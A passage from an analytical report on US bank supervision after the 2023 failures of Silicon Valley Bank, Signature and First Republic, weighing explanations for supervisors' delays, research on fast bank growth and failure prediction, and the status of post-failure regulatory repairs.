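This explanation fits less well with how much the supervisors did. They had issued 54 findings since 2019. In January 2022, at their first board meeting since the hand-over, San Francisco officials told the bank's directors that the problems needed urgent attention. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports Bowman's summary of Starling's second interim review, from testimony that the Federal Reserve published on 30 November 2026. The review found that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not resolved the bank's vulnerabilities. It attributed this to divided responsibility and authority between the Board and the regional Reserve Banks.

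The vice chair's own authority was also unclear. Of the four people who had held the post or performed its functions, three described its authority as that of an executive, and the fourth described a federated arrangement. Such a disagreement could easily slow a difficult decision, although Bowman's summary does not link it to any particular decision about Silicon Valley Bank.

The first two findings are compatible if caution affects some supervisory actions more than others. A missing plan is easy to document and hard to dispute, but an order to sell bonds or raise capital depends on a forecast that could publicly turn out to be wrong. Cautious supervisors might therefore issue many supervisory findings and still avoid the strongest measures.

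But some of the inaction came from examiners misjudging facts they already had, rather than from risk aversion. In March 2019 they reported that the bank's funding came mainly from private equity and venture capital firms, whose deposits moved in large and irregular amounts. In the next full examination, which began in November 2019, examiners again noted very large and volatile depositors. They nevertheless called the deposit base "generally well-diversified" and gave liquidity the top rating. They seem to have been reassured by the bank's large stock of liquid assets and the $6 billion buffer it had set aside.

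### What staff knew by March 2022

Bowman said staff "knew, or should have known" about the bank's vulnerabilities as early as March 2022, about a year before it failed. *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026), a Risk.net article, also gives the interval as about a year. Some coverage gave it as nine months, which is the time between the failure and June 2022, when the Board's surveillance staff put the bank's parent on a watch list.

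March 2022 is a fair date for the underlying weaknesses, and perhaps generous to supervisors. By then they had known for years that the bank depended on one industry. They had issued six liquidity findings and had seen the bank repeatedly exceed its own limit on interest-rate risk. The bank had also been sending them monthly liquidity data since January.

Supervisors did not yet know about large losses because there had not been any. The bank's unrealised losses were modest at the end of 2021, and the Federal Reserve did not begin raising interest rates until March 2022. Supervisors could see that a sharp rise in rates would badly hurt the bank, but they could not know how far rates would rise. That was a good reason to examine the bank's bonds and hedges at once, but not to expect it to fail.

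### Did social media cause the run?

Starling commissioned the consulting firm Charles River Associates to study the part that social media played in the run. According to Bowman, the firm's analysts saw no sign that it had set off the withdrawals or sped them up. They found that 96 percent of the social media activity related to the run appeared only after the bank's failure was inevitable. This matters for judging the supervisors because many people have blamed social media for the run's speed, and a run that nobody could have foreseen would partly excuse them.

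This is reasonable evidence that most posts were reactions to the run, but weaker evidence that social media made no difference. The result depends on when the analysts think failure became inevitable, and a few early posts by well-known investors could have mattered more than thousands of later ones. A count of public posts also misses the private messages and phone calls through which founders and investors warned one another. Economists who studied a large sample of tweets concluded instead that social media did contribute. They found a spike in posts before the failure, in which apparent depositors discussed the bank's troubles and their plans to withdraw.

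PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* (2026) lists the bank's 94 percent share of uninsured deposits among the vulnerabilities that existed before the run. Supervisors could see that figure without predicting what would happen on Twitter. Even if social media left them a few days less to respond, they had already had more than a year to act.

### The dispute over the Starling review

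The public has seen only Bowman's summaries of the two interim reviews. The Federal Reserve did not release the full report behind her September speech, and Starling's co-founder Erich Hoefer said the firm could not share it without its client's permission. As of early December 2026, no final version seems to have appeared.

According to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, the preliminary readout assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, so the first set of findings is a second opinion on much of the same record. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how many people Starling interviewed or how it ruled out the tailoring rule as a cause.

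Warren has attacked the review since early 2026. In a March letter, she told Bowman that deregulation had left the bank "free to load up on risk" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In June she and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Bowman to end the review because of Starling's links to Quarles. Their letter, also published by the committee, cites a 2023 interview, a 2024 public conversation and Quarles's role as chair of an April 2026 Starling report on bank supervision. That report had already emphasised poor governance and "cultural drift" in the 2023 bank failures. The senators acknowledged that they did not know what part, if any, Quarles had in the new review.

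In July Warren asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to investigate the contract. Her letter cites a Politico report that Starling had sought an extension to January 2027, partly because it had trouble reaching former officials and obtaining documents. After the September speech, she called the findings an attempt to rewrite history.

In American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, Starling's founder, Stephen Scott, answered that the firm was interested in "facts, not politics". He said that several of the bank's independent directors had given him their side of the story, which earlier reviews had missed. Between two and nine former Federal Reserve employees had refused to speak to him. Their absence matters because former staff could say whether examiners had been cautious for decades or had become so after 2017.

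Not everyone who wanted a new review shares Bowman's politics. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, supported it because the Federal Reserve's 2023 review did not mention that the bank's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board. Kelleher predicted that the new review would repeat what Bowman had been saying in speeches. The links to Quarles do not make the findings false, and the 2023 reviewers were Federal Reserve staff, so they were not independent either. But readers can at least check Barr's argument against the letters, ratings and data that the Federal Reserve published with it.

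### Which explanation fits which delay

Barr and Bowman are partly explaining different periods. The rules are most useful for explaining why supervisors were slow to pay attention before 2021, while caution and unclear authority help more to explain why they were slow to act after the hand-over. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits five episodes.

| Episode | Looser rules | Policy tone | Cautious culture, unclear authority |
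| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low examination hours, 2018–2020 | Strong: the bank stayed in the regional portfolio | Moderate: staff felt pressure to reduce burdens | Weak: examiners thought the bank was sound |
| Dropped technology memorandum, February 2021 | Weak | Strong, if staff described their motives accurately | Moderate: several offices took part |
| Postponed downgrade, November 2021 | Moderate: the new team had only just arrived | Moderate | Strong |
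| No full review of interest-rate risk, 2022 | Weak | Weak | Weak: the team chose other priorities |
| Unfinished memorandum, 2022–2023 | Weak | Weak: Barr was now in charge | Strong |

Even in the first row, the rules were only part of the cause. The tighter supervision budgets dated from 2017, before the law passed, and the Board chose to raise the threshold for its large-bank portfolio. Bowman's statement that the tailoring mandate did not delay supervisory action could therefore be true even if the Board's own choices delayed the examiners' arrival.

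None of the three explanations explains the missing interest-rate review well. Examiners were willing to criticise the bank in 2022, but they criticised its governance first. The two camps disagree less on this point than they appear to. Quarles complained about the attention given to administrative matters, and Bowman has said that supervisors were "distracted". The lawyer Jeremy Newell told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting. The inspector general, who had no stake in defending either vice chair, also found too much emphasis on process.

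The main disagreement is over where the caution came from. Barr's interviewees said they gathered more evidence than they had in the past. Starling calls the risk aversion long-standing, which implies that it existed before Quarles. Both could be partly right, since a new demand for proof would slow a cautious organisation more than a confident one. If the caution came from the policies of a few years, new leaders could reverse it by openly backing examiners who act. If it is older and results from sharing each decision among many offices, new leaders would have to change who decides.

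Evidence on how supervisors handled other fast-growing banks before 2017 could help to settle this. If the change in tone was the main cause, they should have acted noticeably faster then. If the caution is older, they should have been slow then too.

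## Was this bank an exception, or do fast growers usually outrun supervisors?

Two other large American banks failed within eight weeks of Silicon Valley Bank: Signature Bank in New York on 12 March 2023 and First Republic Bank in San Francisco on 1 May. Both had grown faster than their peers and relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Examiners rated both satisfactory overall until after Silicon Valley Bank closed. Their main federal supervisor was the FDIC, so the Federal Reserve's portfolios and thresholds cannot explain their failures. Studies of many more banks also link fast growth to later trouble, although most fast-growing banks survive.

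| Measure | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature | First Republic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in assets, end of 2019 to end of 2021 | 198% | 134% | 56% |
| Uninsured share of deposits, end of 2022 | 94% | 90% | 68% |
| Date of first overall rating below satisfactory | 17 August 2022 | 11 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 |
| Days from that rating to closure | 205 | 1 | 31 |
| Enforcement action in force at closure | None | None | None |

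A group of 19 similar-sized banks grew by 33 percent over the same two years, by the GAO's count.

### Signature: a team the FDIC could not fill

Signature opened in 2001. It lent mainly to businesses and against commercial property, and it grew by hiring teams of experienced bankers who brought in clients with large deposits. From 2018 it also sought deposits from cryptocurrency companies. In a review of its own supervision of the bank, published on 28 April 2023, the FDIC (2023) reported that about 60 clients each kept more than $250 million at Signature and together held roughly 40 percent of its deposits.

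Examiners saw the danger in this fairly early. In 2019 they lowered the bank's liquidity rating to 3, one step below satisfactory, and told its directors to improve the emergency funding plan. That demand was still unresolved when the bank failed. But examiners kept rating management and the bank as a whole satisfactory, even as the bank more than doubled in size and they repeated the same criticisms every year. In 2021 growth in crypto deposits exceeded the bank's own 10 percent limit, and the bank raised the limit to 35 percent of its total assets. The reviewers thought examiners should have lowered the management rating in the second half of 2021, which would probably have lowered the overall rating too and given examiners grounds to consider an enforcement action.

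A large stock of liquid assets made it hard for supervisors to justify a harsher rating, as it had at Silicon Valley Bank. Signature held almost $30 billion in cash at the end of 2021, and the reviewers accepted that a liquidity rating of 4 would have been hard to support then. A year later its cash had fallen to $6.1 billion.

The FDIC was also slow to put its concerns in writing. Its annual examination report for 2021 reached the bank 347 days after the end of that year, against a median of 167 days for banks in the same programme. The delay held up other letters. In March 2022 examiners began a review of the bank's governance, and in May they told its managers about serious weaknesses. Regional officials held back the letter on that review until the overdue annual report was finished. In the annual report, sent in December, the FDIC called oversight by directors and managers satisfactory.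 In the letter, sent on 23 January 2023, it said that governance needed improvement. Managers had until 9 March to reply and asked for more time. The bank closed on 12 March.

The FDIC had assigned Signature a dedicated team by 2017, when the bank had about $43 billion in assets, rather than waiting for it to reach $100 billion. The FDIC later increased the team's authorised size from three people to nine but could not keep the posts filled. The team had at least one vacancy 60 percent of the time, and 17 people served on it in about six years. When the lead examiner's term ended in 2021, the FDIC advertised the job twice and found no qualified applicant, so a supervisor did it alongside his existing work.

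The FDIC's whole New York office was short of examiners. From 2020, an average of 40 percent of its 61 posts for large-bank examiners were vacant or held by temporary staff. Officials blamed the cost of living in New York, better pay at other regulators and private firms, and easier jobs at the same grade elsewhere in the FDIC. Mainly because of these shortages, the office cancelled or postponed about 30 percent of the reviews of Signature it had planned for 2017 to 2021.

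Total hours do not show how well the FDIC supervised Signature. Examiners spent 15,763 hours on the bank in the 2022 cycle, slightly more than planned and 42 percent more than in 2017. But many of these hours came from temporary staff who did not know the bank, and senior officials had to rewrite some of the team's reports. When the FDIC sent more experienced people in 2022, they found fundamental weaknesses that officials believed had probably existed for years.

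A short seller and several news reports had linked Signature to the troubled crypto industry, and depositors withdrew 20 percent of its deposits on Friday, the day Silicon Valley Bank closed. On Saturday the FDIC cut the bank's overall rating from 2 to 5, the worst grade. By Sunday afternoon customers had asked to withdraw as much as $7.9 billion on Monday morning, and the FDIC calculated that the bank could raise at most $3 billion. New York's regulator closed the bank that evening. FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023) puts the estimated cost to the insurance fund at about $2.4 billion.

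### First Republic: a well-run bank with the wrong bet

First Republic is a harder case, because examiners had good reasons to trust it. It had sold the same product since 1985, mainly large mortgages to wealthy households, and its cumulative credit losses were 0.08 percent of everything it had lent. It also fixed problems quickly when examiners raised them. In a September 2023 review, the FDIC counted only 16 recommendations to the bank in five years, none in its more serious category. FDIC examiners completed every review they had planned and sent their annual reports about a month earlier than the median.

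The bank grew by about 21 percent a year, roughly twice as fast as its peers, and its managers relied on this growth to protect it from changes in interest rates. Each year, about 30 percent of its loans moved to current market rates, and new loans at current rates made up about another 20 percent of the portfolio. About half of its loans therefore kept up with the market each year, but only while the bank kept making new loans and could fund them with cheap deposits. Examiners repeated the managers' reasoning in every annual report and accepted it.

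During the years of low rates, borrowers had increasingly chosen mortgages with rates fixed for ten or thirty years. First Republic regularly estimated how much of its economic value it would lose if interest rates rose by three percentage points. The estimate was 20 percent for the first quarter of 2022, 50 percent for the second and 120 percent for the third, when the loss would have exceeded the full value of the bank's equity. The median for other large banks in the third quarter was 6 percent, and First Republic's own limit was 30 percent.

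Examiners learned in August 2022 that First Republic had exceeded the limit. In November they read in board minutes that the directors had decided only to watch the problem for now. The examiners planned to lower the bank's rating for market risk in their next annual report, due in May 2023, but the bank closed on May 1.

Some of the FDIC's judgements of First Republic had moved in the wrong direction. The agency gives large banks a second, internal grade for the risk they would pose to the insurance fund under stress, and in early 2021 it improved First Republic's from C to B. That year the bank's uninsured deposits grew by 45 percent. In May 2022, two months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, examiners raised the bank's liquidity rating to 1, the top grade, which the reviewers called too generous.

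Examiners also spent less time on the bank as it grew. Its assets rose from $76.5 billion to $155.8 billion, according to the planning documents for the 2018 and 2022 cycles. Over the same period, the hours examiners spent there fell 11 percent, from 17,328 to 15,367. Most officials told the reviewers that the team was big enough, and a bank that sells one familiar product may need less work each year. The reviewers still found the trend counterintuitive and thought the annual plans should have explained it.

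Depositors withdrew more than $100 billion from First Republic in the first quarter of 2023, although eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there in March to restore confidence. By the end of May the FDIC had recorded a loss of $15.6 billion. The reviewers could not say whether earlier criticism would have saved the bank, but they thought real action on interest rates and deposits would have made it less vulnerable. FDIC OIG (2023), a separate review by the agency's inspector general, noted that the bank had met the official definition of well capitalised at every examination.

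### What three failures can and cannot prove

Examiners fell behind these banks for different reasons. At Silicon Valley Bank, they waited for the bank to reach a size threshold and then for a new team. The FDIC could not staff the team it had authorised for Signature. First Republic had a working team of examiners, but they found the bank's managers convincing.

The banks were more alike in how supervisors treated warnings. Examiners at all three identified the reliance on large depositors, but managers expected close relationships to keep those customers. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic seem largely to have shared that confidence. Signature's examiners challenged it but still rated the managers satisfactory. All three banks broke their own limits, and no supervisor treated this as a reason to act quickly. Supervisors gave more weight to current results than to what might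 happen if conditions changed. The FDIC's internal grade for Signature accounted for rapid growth and concentrated deposits, and from 2018 it indicated a heightened risk under stress. The bank's official rating stayed at satisfactory because it measured different things, and only the official rating could easily lead to an enforcement action.

These cases are still weak evidence about fast-growing banks in general. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse helped cause the other two runs, so the three failures are not independent. More importantly, looking for a cause only among failed banks leaves out the banks that grew just as fast and survived. To find out whether growth is a useful warning, researchers have to follow both groups.

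### Does fast growth predict trouble?

In *Why does fast loan growth predict poor performance for banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016) studied 664 listed American banks with more than $2 billion in assets, using data from 1972 to 2013. For each year, they sorted the banks into four equal groups by loan growth over the previous three years. They then compared the groups' later share returns within the same year, so that a recession or boom would affect every group.

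Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks returned 7.4 percentage points a year less than those in the slowest-growing quarter. Adjusting for differences such as size and recent share performance reduced the gap to 5.4 points a year, or 4.3 when the benchmark included only banks. Takeovers alone did not explain the difference.

The banks' accounts suggest why. The fast growers were more profitable than the slow growers at the end of their growth spurt and were setting aside less money for bad loans. Within three years, both differences had reversed. Stock analysts had also expected too much of the fast growers. Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that bankers and investors were too optimistic about the new loans. They find it less plausible that managers knowingly took bad risks for the sake of their pay, because it is hard to see how directors, auditors and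 regulators could have missed that for forty years.

If so, a bank's current profits are most misleading to examiners while it is growing fast. San Francisco's regional team more or less judged Silicon Valley Bank by its current profits.

But the study found that only loan growth predicted poor returns. Growth in other assets, including bonds, had no measurable effect, so the study's results would not have singled out Silicon Valley Bank for the bond growth that ruined it. Signature and First Republic fit the pattern better, since each bank's loans grew by about 21 percent a year in the three years to the end of 2021, against a sample average of 13 percent. But the cause was different even at First Republic, where borrowers were paying and the loans had lost value because interest rates had risen.

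A bank can also earn poor returns without coming close to failure. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studies failure directly, using the accounts of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, with a gap in the 1940s and 1950s. More than 5,000 of these banks failed. On average, a failing bank's assets grew by 34 percent after inflation from ten years to three years before it failed, then shrank in the last two years. The earlier growth was larger in the modern period than before 1934.

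The banks most likely to fail within three to five years are those that have grown fastest and those that have shrunk most. Within the next year, however, the most likely to fail are those that have grown least, often because they are already in decline. A supervisor who waits for rapid growth and visible distress to appear together may therefore act too late.

Correia and colleagues also tested how well a simple model predicts which banks will fail. The model uses a bank's earnings, its reliance on expensive funding (fixed-term deposits and wholesale borrowing), its growth, its age and the state of the economy. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. For failures within a year, the modern version of the model scores about 0.95.

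Growth adds almost nothing to that score. The model scores 0.954 with earnings and funding alone, and 0.953 with growth and economic conditions added, on a slightly smaller sample. A year before a bank fails, its losses are usually visible and its past growth adds little information. For the period before 1934, when accounts were poorer, the same additions raised the score from 0.823 to 0.864. Growth is probably most useful for predicting failure several years ahead, or when the accounts don't show the losses.

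Silicon Valley Bank's accounts did hide its weaknesses. At the end of 2021 it had record earnings and almost no wholesale borrowing, so it would probably have looked safe on the model's two main measures. The model also treats ordinary current accounts as stable funding. That is sensible for a bank with thousands of households as customers, but not for one with a few thousand companies that share the same investors.

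The run was also unusual. In 546 bank failures between 1993 and 2024, deposits fell by an average of 2.5 percent between the bank's last accounts and its closure, and they fell by more than 20 percent in only 3 percent of cases. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money, so a failing bank today usually stays open until officials close it. Supervisors whose experience came from such failures would have expected to decide when a bank closed.

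Rapid asset growth, "usually from aggressive lending", often precedes bank failure, according to economists at the Federal Reserve and MIT quoted by the ABA Banking Journal in April 2026. Silicon Valley Bank was typical in growing fast before it failed and in becoming insolvent, or nearly so, before its depositors ran. It was unusual in the assets it bought and in how quickly it failed.

### How many false alarms?

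Even a very good warning system mostly flags banks that will not fail, because so few banks fail. In Correia and colleagues' modern sample, 0.34 percent of banks fail within a year. If a supervisor accepts wrongly flagging 10 percent of the survivors, the model catches 92 percent of the failures. For 10,000 banks, these rates give the following result.

| | Will fail within a year | Will survive | Total |
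| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 31 | 997 | 1,028 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 8,969 | 8,972 |
| Total | 34 | 9,966 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged bank will fail is therefore:

31 ÷ 1,028 ≈ 3 percent

So about 32 flagged banks survive for each one that fails. The flag is still informative, since it raises the estimated chance of failure ninefold, from 0.34 percent to 3 percent. But a supervisor who imposed strict orders on every flagged bank would be wrong 97 percent of the time.

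That result uses the full model, and a warning based on growth alone would be cruder. About 1 percent of modern banks fail within three years. If the fastest-growing fifth failed at twice that rate (an illustrative assumption, not an estimate from the study), flagging all of them would catch 40 percent of the failures, but 98 of every 100 flagged banks would survive the three years.

Supervisors can reduce false alarms by waiting until a bank's condition worsens. Among modern banks in the worst 5 percent for both earnings and reliance on expensive funding, 27 percent fail within three years. But by the time a bank reaches that point, many of the losses have already happened, and the supervisor has lost the time an early warning would have provided.

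The harm from false alarms depends mainly on how supervisors respond to them. If an extra review of a flagged bank costs $1 million, reviewing 33 banks to reach one that will fail costs $33 million. Signature's failure cost the insurance fund about $2.4 billion, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they reduced a loss that size by 1.4 percent. The case is weaker for most failing banks, which are far smaller. Fast growth is a good reason to review a bank closely, but supervisors need better evidence than growth alone before ordering it to sell assets or stop growing, because such an order costs a healthy bank much more than a review does.

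False alarms are also easier to tolerate among large banks because supervisors have so few to check. Ten percent of the GAO's group of 19 banks is about two. The Federal Reserve could have examined every bank of that size that had doubled its assets in two years, even if most of the examinations found nothing.

### Does more supervision make banks safer?

Comparing closely supervised banks with others cannot show whether examiners make a difference, because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them. Examiners' hours at Silicon Valley Bank more than tripled between 2020 and 2022, and the bank failed a few months later. Across many banks, the extra attention to troubled ones would make supervision look harmful even if it helped, much as hospitals can look harmful because their patients are sicker than people at home. Researchers need cases where banks received more or less attention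 for reasons unrelated to their own condition.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, shows that the largest banks in each of the twelve Federal Reserve districts get more of their supervisors' time, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks near the top of one district might rank much lower in another where the banks are bigger. The paper therefore matches top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts, and compares their performance.

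The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that closer supervision can reduce risk with little loss of growth or profit, and also that more examiners would not necessarily have slowed Silicon Valley Bank's growth. The comparison relies on the matched banks being alike in everything that matters except their rank, and a leading local bank may differ in ways missing from the data, such as having more cautious owners.

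Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend's 2022 paper, *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, models a supervisor who divides a fixed number of hours among banks. The model includes supervisors' tendency to spend more hours on riskier banks, so the paper can estimate that tendency and the effect of the hours together. It finds that supervision significantly reduces risk and has large economies of scale, meaning that a bank twice as big needs less than twice the hours. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the model describes the way supervisors allocate their time.

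Planned hours per billion dollars of assets fell by about half at both Signature and First Republic between the first and last cycles that the FDIC reviewed. Economies of scale make part of that fall reasonable, but they do not explain why First Republic got fewer hours in total after it had doubled in size.

The same study estimates that the Federal Reserve raised risk on average across all banks when it moved supervisory hours towards the largest ones after 2008, because smaller banks lost examiners' time. Unless the Federal Reserve had hired more people, more hours for Silicon Valley Bank in 2020 would also have had to come from other work.

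The closest thing to an experiment began in 1983, when the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations, a kind of mortgage lender, in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its supervisory staff did not move with it, so for a time the district had far fewer people to examine its lenders. The lenders had done nothing to cause the shortage. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) that these lenders took more risk, grew faster, and failed more often and at greater cost than similar institutions elsewhere.

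The main problem with this evidence is that oil and property prices in Texas collapsed soon afterwards, which would have ruined some lenders under any supervisor. This weakens the evidence on failures more than the evidence on growth, because a slump does not normally make lenders expand. Savings and loan associations in the 1980s were also unusual because many were already close to insolvency, so their owners had little to lose by gambling. Even so, the episode clearly resembles the one at the FDIC's New York office, where examiners also chose not to take the jobs on offer.

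In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), Correia, Luck and Verner find that examiners foresee most bank failures with considerable accuracy, and that stricter supervisors make troubled banks admit their losses and close sooner. So if fast growers usually outrun their supervisors, it is seldom because nobody notices the trouble before the bank fails. Their earlier paper, *Failing Banks*, describes both depositors and supervisors as slow to react to signs of weakness that were visible in public accounts.

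None of these results transfers easily to a bank with $200 billion in assets. They are averages over many institutions, most much smaller, and they measure risk largely through loans and earnings. They also reflect how much attention banks received more than how examiners used it. First Republic's examiners were punctual and thorough, yet they accepted the bank's view of its main risk. Silicon Valley Bank got far more examination hours in 2022, but its examiners spent most of them on governance. The research therefore supports sending examiners in 2019, when the bank had about $70 billion in assets and could still have changed what it bought, more than it supports adding examiners in 2022.

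## Which repairs have been made, and would they have caught this bank?

The Federal Reserve has finished few of the repairs that would have brought supervisors to Silicon Valley Bank sooner or made them act faster. Its guidance on moving a growing bank between supervisory portfolios was overdue in March 2026, and in August 2026 the Fed was still working on its criteria for escalation. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, has instead concentrated on telling examiners to spend their time on risks that could seriously damage a bank's finances. That focus would probably have helped in 2022, when examiners were busy with governance while the bank's bonds lost value. It would have helped less in the previous two years, and might have slowed examiners down.

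### Guidance for growing banks

The repair that best fits the bank's history is guidance on handing a bank over from one supervisory portfolio to another. The Federal Reserve's inspector general called for it in its fourth recommendation, and the Board had promised to issue it by 31 December 2024. The Board told the inspector general that the guidance would set out how soon to appoint a lead examiner and a team, and how the two portfolios should share information.

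In September 2025, the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Open Recommendations Made to the Board of Governors* (2025) still listed the recommendation as "agency action", which means the Board had reported starting work on it. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) listed it as still open on 31 March 2026, fifteen months after the deadline.

If the guidance had existed in 2020 and required a team to be ready when a bank passed $100 billion in assets, large-bank examiners could have started at Silicon Valley Bank in January 2021. Their actual first liquidity examination produced six findings in about three months, so similar findings might have reached the bank in April 2021 instead of November. In April, much of the bank's bond-buying was still ahead. No other repair on the inspector general's list would have gained so much time at such a useful point.

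Five of the inspector general's seven recommendations on the bank remained open in March 2026. To meet one of them, the Board need only remind examination teams what its surveillance reports are for and tell them to read the reports closely. That seems easy to do, and it matters because those reports flagged the bank's unrealised losses in June 2022. The Board has completed the other two recommendations, which cover how large-bank examiners plan their work, and guidance telling them to assess financial indicators as well as future risks. Examiners who followed that guidance in 2022 would have had good reason to move the interest-rate review ahead of some governance work.

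The inspector general also reviewed the supervision of Silvergate, the Californian bank that began winding down in the same week. Eight of the twelve recommendations from that review were still open in March 2026. One is for guidance on fast-growing banks, with parameters for recognising dangerous growth and the actions examiners should take, including when to escalate. This guidance would be the closest thing to a trigger based on how fast a bank grows.

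The inspector general did not propose a number, but the group's quarterly figures show when different triggers would have caught it. A trigger at 25 percent growth in a year would have caught Silicon Valley Bank's parent on 30 June 2020, when it had $85.7 billion in assets. A trigger at 50 percent would have caught it on 31 December 2020, about when its assets passed $100 billion anyway. The lower trigger would have given supervisors six more months, but it would also have flagged more healthy banks, because deposits were rising at many banks in 2020.

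### The novel-activities programme

In August 2023 the Federal Reserve set up a programme to supervise banks' "novel activities", mainly cryptocurrency business and partnerships with technology firms that offer banking services to the public. The programme covered banks of any size that engaged in these activities, and its specialists worked alongside each bank's usual examiners. The Federal Reserve announced the end of the programme in August 2025 and returned the work to ordinary supervision.

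The programme would probably have done little at Silicon Valley Bank, which had unusual customers but failed through ordinary activities: taking deposits and buying government-backed bonds. Silvergate was a better candidate because the Federal Reserve supervised it and it held many crypto deposits. Signature had crypto deposits too, but the programme could not have covered it because its federal supervisor was the FDIC. The programme's practice of sending specialists to banks below $100 billion, without waiting for them to move to another supervisory portfolio, is worth keeping. A similar group for banks with fast growth or concentrated deposits could have visited Silicon Valley Bank in 2019.

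### The law that forces action when capital falls

All the repairs described so far depend on officials choosing to act. Prompt corrective action, which Congress passed in 1991, removes some of that choice. It sorts banks into five categories by capital and attaches consequences to each. The table uses core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, one of several ratios that regulators check.

| Category | Core capital ratio | Main consequences |
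| --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Normally closure within 90 days |

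Silicon Valley Bank's parent reported a capital ratio of 12.1 percent at the end of 2022, nearly twice the level required for the top category. Deducting all its unrealised bond losses would have cut the ratio to about half a percent, which is "significantly undercapitalised" at best. The law applies to the bank rather than its parent, but the bank made up most of the group. The law did not constrain the bank because accounting rules kept most of the losses out of reported capital.

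Even if the law had counted those losses, it would have required action late. By the group's figures, unrealised losses of roughly $11 billion before tax would have brought the ratio down to 4.5 percent. Total losses were about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 and $17.7 billion a year later. If they had grown evenly, they would have reached $11 billion around August 2022, when supervisors downgraded the bank. The bank would then have needed to raise capital just as its losses were becoming obvious to investors.

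Capital had been a late signal in earlier crises too. In 2011 the GAO reviewed the more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which had cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action after 2008 and then failed caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never gone through it. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average, but regulators often took no enforcement action or took it only in the final days before failure.

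The GAO tested other indicators, including asset quality and liquidity, and found that they were important predictors of failure. It also surveyed 29 experts from research, industry and regulators, and 23 agreed that the law needed changing. They favoured three options:

- adding a measure of each bank's risk profile to the capital categories
- raising the capital ratios that separate the categories
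- adding another trigger, such as poor asset quality or concentrated assets.

Higher capital ratios would not have caught Silicon Valley Bank, because its reported capital was far above them. A trigger based on asset quality would have missed it too, since the government backed most of its bonds, and a simple liquidity measure would have made it look safer than its peers. A measure of risk profile could have caught it, but only if the measure counted interest-rate risk or reliance on a few kinds of depositor. The experts warned that success would depend on how regulators designed each option.

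The GAO had asked regulators only to consider these options. The regulators discussed them in January 2013, set up a working group, and raised the capital ratios that year. By June 2015 they were still weighing the arguments on other triggers. The GAO marked the recommendation as implemented because the regulators had considered the options. In March 2024 the GAO put the idea to Congress instead, and as of February 2026 Congress had not acted, according to the GAO.

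### Five recommendations from November 2024

In November 2024 the GAO followed up with a study of how all three federal bank regulators escalate their concerns. These are the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks. The study made two recommendations to the Federal Reserve and three to the FDIC. The table gives the status of each recommendation in the GAO's latest updates, which run to March 2026.

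| Recommendation | Agency's reply | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve: decide whether to issue enforceable standards on governance and risk management | Neither agreed nor disagreed; said in May 2025 that it was assessing options | Open |
| Federal Reserve: finish the early-intervention rule that the Dodd-Frank Act requires | Neither agreed nor disagreed; says other rules cover much of it | Open |
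| FDIC: keep a central record of its less serious findings as well as the serious ones | Agreed | Implemented |
| FDIC: make managers consult large-bank examiners before changing their findings | Generally agreed | Implemented |
| FDIC: consider rotating the managers who oversee large banks' cases | Disagreed | Open |

The FDIC has carried out two of its three repairs, but it was not Silicon Valley Bank's main supervisor. Those changes would have been more relevant at Signature. On rotation, the FDIC argues that these managers guard against examiners growing too close to a bank.

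Enforceable governance standards could have given supervisors much stronger grounds to act. In 2021 the Federal Reserve adopted a formal rule against taking enforcement action for a breach of guidance alone, and most of its governance expectations for banks were guidance. The OCC has had enforceable standards since 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and its examiners told the GAO that these make escalation easier. Similar standards at the Federal Reserve would have covered Silicon Valley Bank from about 2018. Federal Reserve officials replied that supervisory findings were enough to deal with weak governance, and that they could already act against any unsafe practice. But they had those powers in 2022 and did not finish an enforcement action.

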